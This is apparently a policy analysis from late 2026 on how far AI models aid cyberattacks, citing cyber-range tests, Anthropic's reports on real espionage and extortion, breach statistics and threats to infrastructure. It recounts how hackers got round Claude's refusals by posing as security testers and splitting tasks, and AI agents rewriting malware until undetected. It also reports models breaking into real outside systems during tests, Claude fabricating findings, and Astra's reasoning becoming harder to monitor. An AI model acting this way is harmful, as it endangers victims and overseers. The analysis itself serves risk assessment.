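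OpenAI can still release a model with this rating if safeguards are in place during development and before release. The company released Astra, with stronger protections, about a month after its August pauses in training. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Accounts that look risky get refusals on a wider range of questions. Thesis9 describes a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for security professionals whom OpenAI approves and monitors.

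A model that refuses 91.5 per cent of jailbreak requests still answers about one in twelve. That would be poor protection if a single answer were enough to do the damage. An attack that takes 15 hours gives the model many more occasions to refuse and monitoring systems more chances to detect it. However, a jailbreak that works once may keep working.

To guard against the model itself, OpenAI also monitors everything Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning. Before staff use a model, OpenAI must complete alignment tests that can block it. But InfoQ reports that OpenAI says Astra's reasoning has become substantially harder to monitor. That weakens a safeguard against a model acting on its own. It matters less for catching criminal customers, because OpenAI can read their requests directly.

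### Break-ins during testing

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real outside systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means. These incidents, which include the Hugging Face break-in, show that the ability carries over from simulations to real networks, at least poorly protected ones, but they point to a risk of loss of control rather than misuse.

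### What the tests leave out

Alert defenders can make a large difference. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the results of an exercise in which its own staff, not an AI model, broke into two organisations. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy resembles the government organisation, since its automated tools had nobody to alert. A median attack of 15 hours would give an attentive security team plenty of time to respond, but many organisations do not have such a team.

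Models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's shorter tasks, the average success rate on network attacks rose from 94 per cent with Sol to 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on finding and exploiting flaws from 85 to 100 per cent. The rate on evasion rose from 51 to 52 per cent. AISI's April ranges did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so they do not show whether it could have set off fewer.

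GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts against the same network, Zero Energy. This result measures how reliably the model beats that network, not what share of the world's networks it could beat. A criminal gang can attack many companies and exploit whichever ones prove weak, but a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry has to get past that ministry's defenses.

The tests also stop before the harm begins. The goal in Zero Energy was administrative control of one part of the network. A criminal would still have to steal data or shut systems down, then get paid without being caught. Thesis9 points out that the test did not measure whether a model could keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

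### What the tests may understate

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Models might do better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them. In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so some of its failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use a whole system of models, tools and software. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, has a commercial interest in greater spending on cyber defence, but AISI's own caveats support its argument. A team of agents could divide up a large network or try several routes at once, which a test of a single agent would not measure.

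Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April, would have about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a defence that stops the model once may stop it every time, and each failure may alert the target. But an attacker can avoid both problems by moving on to a different target.

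A model need not be reliable against real companies to be profitable for an attacker, so falling costs matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI released the two models about eleven weeks apart. Suppose an attacker ran GPT-6.2 Astra against 1,000 companies at $168 each and breached one in a hundred. The total would be $168,000, or $16,800 for each company breached, which a single modest ransom could repay. The success rate is invented, and the total excludes the cost of getting around the safeguards.

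### What a person still has to do

Poor questions and bad advice held back the novices in the laboratory trial. On Zero Energy, the Astra models did not need anyone to ask good questions. They could try an idea, see at once whether it worked and correct it themselves. Hacking also takes almost no manual skill.

This also makes uplift harder to define. If a model does nearly all the work, the difference between a novice and an expert shrinks, and what matters most is who can get access to the model. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Its specialists set up the machines and tools, and switched off the safeguards with OpenAI's cooperation. A novice would have to get past the safeguards, prepare the attack and choose a victim. Those tasks are probably much easier than keeping human cells alive, but nobody appears to have tested novices on them with these models.

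A wave of computer break-ins is easier to contain than an epidemic, because a software company can send all its users a fix for the flaw that attackers are using.

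## How have real attackers used AI, and has the damage grown?

Real attackers, unlike the models on AISI's cyber ranges, face working safeguards and victims who may fight back. Evidence of how well they have done comes mainly from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for, and national agencies, which count the victims.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

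The hackers chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The hackers approved the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness and what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

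Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests. The hackers got around this by posing as security firm employees testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

Security experts disagreed about how much of this was new. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check. Anthropic replied that it had shared them privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, complained that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up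 or how often people had to step in. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get more out of these models than anyone else.

Tentler's doubt now looks weaker, because tests in 2026 showed models taking over whole networks. Beaumont was right about the techniques, but Anthropic's main claim was about whether AI or people did the work. Easterly's complaint is harder to answer, and Anthropic conceded part of it. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90 per cent figure apparently excludes that work. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. This is a better indication of uplift,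 though outsiders cannot check it either.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, so it is better evidence of what attackers usually want from a model than any single campaign. It sorts the accounts' activity using a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

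| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a breached network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, which was the clearest sign of a dangerous user. Those accounts averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

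The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score measures how worrying an account looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so someone who writes working malware and never uses it can still score highly. The rise is therefore a reason for concern about what attackers are trying to do, but it does not measure damage.

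A larger problem is that the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It excludes anyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model themselves. It also misses the users who hid their purpose best, who may well be the most skilled. We therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of the world's hackers use AI, or whether that share is growing.

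It also counts accounts rather than victims, and a few accounts may do most of the harm. The Chinese espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but it got the maximum score because its software linked those techniques into a nearly automatic attack.

### Russian spies and an extortion ring

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes hackers who used Claude during live break-ins, as the Chinese group had. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. Like the report's biological cases, they are notable examples rather than typical ones.

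One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, spied on governments and the defence industry. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and counts more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It took mail from at least eight other organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

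Claude helped at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. The group also had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. When defenders learned to recognise a piece of malware, they used to gain some time while the attackers built a new one, but that delay may now be much shorter.

In the other case, Anthropic banned several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that makes money by stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to make the victim pay. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One member broke into a software supplier and used that access to steal data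 from about 200 of its customers.

The attackers moved quickly, going from a single stolen login token to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all of the work and gained access to more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. The attackers often did not understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the model.

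A French-speaking activist working alone achieved almost as much, which would probably have taken a team a few years ago. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media and think tanks, and then published a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name.

Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step. Those cases would probably fall outside the cyber part of California's SB 53 because of that human oversight, regardless of how much damage they did.

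### Why were the strongest models absent?

Anthropic found no hacking case that involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. All the hackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

One reading is that the safeguards worked. Fable and Mythos have stricter protections against hacking, and most criminals never had access to Mythos Preview. Some did want a better model. A Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier robbed hotel booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed.

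The other reading is that weaker models were good enough. The hackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, deceptive messages and unpatched software, none of which requires a model that can defeat a hardened network. Weaker models could also do some of the harder work. A group that included two Chinese computer science students used Claude to search a major security product for unknown flaws and confirmed several in its own laboratory.

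Both readings are probably true. Limits on the strongest models may well have kept their abilities from criminals, but they did not stop the thefts that criminals were already committing with weaker ones. It is also possible that somebody misused Fable without Anthropic noticing.

### What the British figures show

If AI had greatly increased the damage from hacking, national totals should eventually show it. Britain's count of serious attacks rose sharply and then fell. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to National Technology News (*‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*). The next year it handled only 80, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The number of incidents that needed the agency's support also fell, from 429 to 337.

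Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, serious attacks became rarer in the same months that Anthropic was catching spies and extortionists. The total more than doubled one year and fell by 60 per cent the next. Swings that large would hide a moderate effect of AI in either direction, though a very large effect would have been harder to miss.

The British count ends in August 2026, but in November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The software works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the software exploits, and thinks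 ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

The attacks are also easy for an alert defender to spot, though the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier. GTG-20006 was already working on stealth. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks knocked systems offline and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. A foothold may do no harm for months, so some of the damage from this autumn's attacks may not have appeared yet.

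### Japan's sudden jump

*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short paper by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission on recent data leaks, counts the reports that businesses filed after someone gained unauthorised access to personal data.

| Month of report, 2026 | Reports | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 1 |
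| July | 212 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 |

Reports averaged about ten a day in September and 52 a day in the first 16 days of October. Those 16 days also brought more reports of very large leaks than the previous six months combined, so a rise in trivial cases cannot fully explain the increase. For comparison, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the entire previous fiscal year.

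The figure of 260 million people is about twice Japan's population because it counts a person once for each leak. The number of reports can also exceed the number of break-ins. If hackers break into a contractor that stores data for 50 shops, the contractor and every shop may file a report. This may have happened often, since *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a sharp rise in such breaches. But the count leaves out banks and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere.

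*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. The commission's paper does not mention AI. The timing fits the NCSC's account of a rise since September, and such a sudden increase suggests attackers had gained something new. It could have been an AI tool, but a flaw in one widely used product or a break-in at one large contractor could have caused a similar increase.

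### What the attacks cost

Constantin cites British government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs the country's organisations £14.7 billion a year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, and the NCSC thinks this attack helped hold the economy's growth to 0.1 per cent in one quarter. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) cites an estimate that the ransomware attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer cost more than £300 million.

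Both attacks predate the models that did so well in the 2026 tests, so they are better evidence of what one successful break-in can cost than of what AI has added. Anthropic seldom gives dollar figures for its own cases, but in one, the criminal hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data.

Ransomware counts are even less reliable, because they depend partly on what criminals say about themselves. The security company NCC Group (2026) attributes 340 attacks in the first quarter of 2026 to the most active gang, Qilin. It doubts the activity of two newer gangs, with 149 and 136 attacks, because few of their victims have been verified. Insurers should have better figures, since they check claims before paying them, but they too would have to find out whether the attacker had used AI.

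### Why it is hard to isolate AI's share

A victim can usually see which accounts and machines an intruder used, but not whether a person or a model was typing. AI agents often run the same security tools that human hackers do. Great speed can suggest a model, although ordinary scripts are fast too. An AI company can read the requests sent to its model but may never learn what happened to the victim.

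Even a perfect record of AI-assisted attacks would not show how much harm AI has caused, because some of those attacks would have happened without it. Suppose a gang used to break into 40 companies a year by hand and now breaks into 60 with a model's help. All 60 attacks are AI-assisted, but AI added only 20 of them. If the gang instead uses the model to replace half its members and still breaks into 40 companies, every attack is AI-assisted, but the victims are no worse off than before.

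In early November, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the record numbers that software makers were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements could both be true if attackers switched to AI faster than they increased their output, or if they used it mainly on old weaknesses rather than the newly found flaws.

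### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Software maintainers also find flaws with the same models that criminals use. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. A British government pilot ran frontier models on the government's own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

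A software flaw remains dangerous after a patch is written because each organisation still has to install the patch, often after checking that it will not break anything else, and some machines are too old to receive it. Attackers can also use the patch to locate the flaw. Anthropic found criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws before victims had updated. Finding more flaws can therefore lead to more attacks for a while, even if the software ends up safer. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest patches. It now advises organisations to prepare for what its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls a "patch wave" (quoted in The Record).

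Fixing software flaws also does not stop attackers who steal a password or trick an employee with a false message. Many of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen logins. Finding flaws faster would have helped those victims much less than stricter control over who could log in.

David Chismon of the NCSC gives a more general reason why attackers gain first, as Martin reported in September. An attack either works or fails, so an AI agent gets immediate feedback and can try again. Defenders often lack that feedback and have to act on systems that people are using. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a company's email may do as much harm as the hacker it was meant to stop, so a person has to approve its actions.

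The NCSC's annual review nevertheless says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can watch and change them. This is consistent with Chismon, who was writing about the near term. But an organisation benefits only if it uses this advantage. A large software company can put thousands of agents to work on its own code, while a small hospital supplier may have one technician who is already months behind on updates. AI could make the best-defended organisations safer while making the worst-defended ones easier to attack.

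### How severe has it been?

State spies, extortionists and at least one lone activist have already used commercial models to break into real organisations. In several cases the model did work that would otherwise have needed a team. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence on biological weapons.

The recorded harm is serious but ordinary. Hackers have stolen identity records, payment details, private messages and military technology, and have tried to extort money. The drone designs could matter on the battlefield, and nobody can put a dollar value on that. But nobody has publicly linked a death to any of these intrusions, and none has a recorded cost near the $1 billion at which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would treat an incident as a catastrophe. Even Jaguar Land Rover's direct costs, about $260 million, were around a quarter of that.

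As attacks take less work, the number of victims will probably grow before the worst attacks become more damaging. When a model can break into a company in a few hours, criminals can rob companies that weren't worth the trouble before, but the most that any one company can pay stays the same. Japan's October figures may be the first national sign of this. If so, the damage from AI-assisted hacking has started to grow, but through many crimes that each fall far below the thresholds in the laws.

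## Can attackers with AI disable power, water or hospitals?

Critical infrastructure usually includes fuel, transport and telecoms as well as power, water and hospitals. Attackers would mostly reach these services by hacking, but attacks on them are listed separately from other cyber misuse because the harm is physical and can kill.

Patients can die when an attack takes down a hospital's computers, and restoring the files from a backup does not undo those deaths. Power failures also disrupt other services, because water pumps, phone masts and card payments all need electricity. In April 2025 a failure of voltage control, with no attacker involved, blacked out nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for hours, and in places until the next morning. Trains stopped on the line, phone networks gradually lost service as their batteries ran down, and several people died, some of them apparently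 from generator fumes.

### From the office to the machinery

A water company uses office computers for email, bills and staff records. It also uses operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. For instance, a controller at a water tower reads the level in the tank and starts a pump when the level drops.

An attacker who has every password in a utility's billing department may still be unable to start a pump. Careful operators separate the office network from the one that controls equipment, and allow only a few guarded connections between them. The controllers use their own languages, and many are decades old. An intruder who reaches one may see only a list of numbered values, without labels to show which belongs to a valve and which to a thermometer. To cause serious damage, the intruder has to understand the physical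 process, such as how fast the pressure rises and what breaks first.

Safety systems are another obstacle for attackers. Some are separate controllers that shut a plant down when a reading passes a limit. Others are mechanical, like a relief valve that opens under pressure whatever the computers are doing.

Staff can also switch off the automation and work by hand. Two New Jersey water utilities did this in the summer of 2026 after attacks took down their automated systems, and both said service continued (ABC13 Houston, *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*, 2026). However, The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

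Attackers can sometimes avoid most of these obstacles. Some operators connect controllers directly to the internet, often so that technicians don't have to drive to a remote pump, and an attacker can then reach the controllers without first breaking into the office network. Hospital treatment depends on patient records, laboratory results and blood matching, which run on fairly ordinary computers, so an attacker can delay an operation without touching specialised equipment.

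### What earlier attacks achieved

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is still the most destructive known attack on industrial controllers. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Over several months it wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Its makers knew the plant in detail and reportedly tested the malware on real centrifuges first.

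In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for one to six hours. The US later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The hackers had spent months inside the power companies' networks, and crews restored supply by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, malware that automated more of the attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power for about an hour. For comparison, Hurricane Beryl left more than two million customers around Houston without power in 2024, some for over a week.

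Triton, malware that the United States linked to a Russian state research institute, targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It caused two emergency shutdowns and no injuries, apparently because the attackers made a mistake. If it had worked as intended, the plant might have had no automatic protection when something else went wrong.

The Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals locked its operator's office computers with ransomware. They did not reach the pipeline's controllers, but the company stopped the pipeline for about five days to keep the attack from spreading. Filling stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

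Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably killed more people than any attack on industrial equipment. A 2024 attack on a laboratory company in London led hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments and about 1,700 procedures over several months. One of the hospital trusts later named a long wait for a blood test result among the factors in a patient's death. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. That total is close to SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, but it is spread over many attacks.

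US agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, in sectors including energy, water, transport and communications. They believe the group wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, but it has caused no known outage.

States carried out the attacks on machinery and took months or years to prepare them, and both Ukrainian blackouts ended within hours. Criminals did at least as much harm to the public by attacking ordinary office systems that essential services depended on. Evidence that AI can take over an office network is therefore more relevant to hospitals and pipelines than to the grid.

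### Which obstacles AI could lower

AI seems most likely to help attackers by making unfamiliar equipment easier to understand. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports experts' view that the expertise and effort required used to discourage hackers from attacking industrial systems, and that AI is changing this. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks gives an example in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). Attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it, but a model can read the manuals for them.

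AI can also help attackers get from a company's office network to its industrial network where the two are imperfectly separated. The best models can now take over a simulated company network starting from a foothold inside it, and the connection to the industrial side often starts on the office network. An agent can keep searching for that connection when a person might give up.

Knowledge of the physical process is harder to get from a model. A model can explain how water treatment works in general, but the details of a particular plant are recorded in its drawings and known to its engineers. An attacker who steals the drawings could have a model interpret them, which would probably save weeks. Trial and error worked well for the Astra models on AISI's network, but it is riskier in a plant, where a wrong command may trip a safety system and alert the staff.

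AI cannot disable a mechanical relief valve or stop an engineer from using manual controls. But it could let one group attack many sites at once, and a region may not have enough engineers to operate them all by hand.

Even a failed attack may disrupt a service, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic (Sabin 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). A novice with an AI agent might therefore cause a shutdown by accident, without understanding the plant, although causing a controlled and lasting one would be much harder.

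### Tests on simulated industrial systems

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range, because it got stuck on the office part. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed the range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

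AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so it could complete the industrial steps once it got past the office ones. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be between about 7 and 65 per cent. AISI describes its ranges of that time as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. A real plant may also have staff who notice a pump behaving oddly, even if they know nothing about hacking.

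In the newer Zero Energy range, the goal was to control part of a company network rather than machinery, so AISI's published results do not show how well the Astra models would perform against a simulated plant. Because the Astra models far surpassed earlier models on office networks, the May result probably understates what the best models can do now.

The security company Frenos tested a narrower skill, planning an attack without carrying it out. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while three others that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of the time. The best open-weight model from outside the United States reached 36.2 per cent, and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

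Sabin reports that Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scorers lacked the ability or refused to help. Frenos sells protection for industrial systems, and its co-founder Harry Thomas argues that better supporting software would have raised the scores. But a plan that looks right on paper may still fail on real equipment, where a controller may have been rewired without any record of the change. The open-weight result may be the more important one, because no company can withdraw that model from an attacker.

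### AI-assisted attempts on real services

An intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, is the clearest documented case of a model targeting industrial equipment on its own initiative. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026), summarising an investigation by the security company Dragos, reports that the AI mapped the internal network, identified a gateway to industrial systems as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and began trying passwords. The attacker had no previous knowledge of industrial control. Small Wars Journal (2026) writes that the attackers used AI to "pivot" from the office side to operational technology, but Viakoo's summary says that operational technology was not breached.

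The largest recent wave of attacks on utilities hit American water systems in July 2026, during the war with Iran. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed systems in at least 12 states, most often controllers connected directly to a mobile modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Minnesota alone had more than 30 targets, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). The intruders changed passwords and network addresses. Some utilities issued boil-water notices or switched to manual operation, and water pressure changed in some towns. CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption. Many suspect an Iranian group, but TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes the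 attribution as uncertain.

AI's part in this is easy to overstate. In August, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a widely used make of industrial controller. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) relays the agencies' statement that this was "not a theoretical risk". But the activity they described was reconnaissance and "capability development", as quoted in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026). This is evidence that AI helped someone prepare, but it does not establish that AI caused the boil-water notices. Attackers may not need much AI to disrupt a controller that anyone can reach from the internet.

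Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant at about the same time, leading to a four-day shutdown. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. The kind of plant and the devices involved remain unknown, and nothing in the account links the attack to AI.

Extortionists have an obvious reason to exaggerate, so their claims to control equipment need particular caution. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the extortion group that used Claude in its break-ins, said they could remotely change the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. A home charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts, so switching 100,000 of them together could shift demand by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station unit. Anthropic reports the claim but does not confirm it, say how many chargers were involved,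 or give any sign that anyone used the ability.

### The FBI's warning

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". The notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term, which doesn't indicate how strong the models are.

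In this notice, the FBI counts government offices and police forces as "critical infrastructure", so an attack on it need not involve a power station. The attacks range from reconnaissance to data theft, and the FBI reports no outage and no control of physical equipment. Its advice mostly concerns websites, cloud accounts and suppliers' systems, which are part of office IT.

Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named neither victims nor culprits, and that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure organisations. In a November notice, the FBI listed energy, healthcare and telecommunications among the industries that users of one automated hacking tool had targeted since August. Officials blamed technical faults for most of the large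 computer outages that disrupted American services that autumn.

| Case | AI's part | Access | Control of equipment | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Found an industrial gateway and tried passwords | Internal network | None | None reported on the industrial side |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Unproven; agencies later found AI-generated scripts aimed at controllers | Exposed controllers | Some settings changed | Local: pressure changes, boil-water notices, manual operation |
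| British power plant | None reported | Reported by the press | Unknown | Four-day shutdown; no effect on wider supply |
| Home car chargers | Claude assisted the group's break-ins | Energy company's systems | Claimed only | None reported |
| Campaigns in the FBI's December warning | Automated much of the intrusion | Organisations in several sectors | None reported | None reported |

### How soon could a serious outage come?

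People who expect such an attack soon argue that these services were protected because few attackers had the skill to disable them, and that AI is making that skill easier to acquire. Steve Swick, a former security chief at American Electric Power, told reporters that the clock "is moving faster than we've ever seen". The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, many of them poorly defended, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, predicted in testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that cheaper attacks will put small water, energy and health operators at particular risk. Meserole also warned that developers abroad can copy abilities from leading models into open ones without copying the safeguards.

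On the opposing view, states remain the main danger, and they hold back mostly for reasons other than a lack of skill. A government that blacks out a rival's cities invites retaliation and gives away access that took years to build. Volt Typhoon's long period without a disruptive attack fits this account. US intelligence agencies said in 2023 that China would almost certainly consider attacking American infrastructure if it thought a major conflict was near, which implies that the timing depends more on politics than on technology. Criminals have reasons for restraint too. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the gang responsible said it wanted money rather than trouble for society, and it shut down within about a week under pressure from the authorities.

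If Iran was responsible for the July attacks, the public evidence fits two explanations for the modest damage. Its hackers may not have known how to do worse, in which case better AI would make the next wave more dangerous. Or they may have chosen to send a warning rather than cause a disaster, although a country at war has much less reason to hold back. Restraint by states would also not protect against lone activists or terrorists, whose abilities a capable model would increase most.

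Small, local disruptions are already happening and will probably become more common. Hospitals seem to face the nearest lethal danger, because extortion gangs already use AI to break into similar organisations and can delay treatment without any industrial knowledge. An attack could also lead an operator to shut down as a precaution at any time, as Colonial Pipeline did. A long regional blackout looks considerably further off for novices, even with the best models, because they would have to disable many different sites and then stop engineers from restoring power. A hostile state might cause one sooner, but it would depend less on AI.

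There is little evidence for these judgements. No public trial has measured how far novices using current models can get in attacking real industrial equipment. AISI's simulated plant had no defenders, though AISI says it is adding active defences to its test ranges. Victims and agencies rarely publish enough to show whether an intruder understood the machinery or reached it by chance. For the July water attacks, knowing this would be more useful than another planning test score.

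## What happened when access to leading models was restricted over cyber risk?

In April 2026, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. The company had planned this restriction and has loosened it in stages. In June, about a day after a phone call, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models from foreigners, and Anthropic responded by shutting them off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it.

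### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with a programme to give selected defenders access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

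Eleven large organisations joined at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

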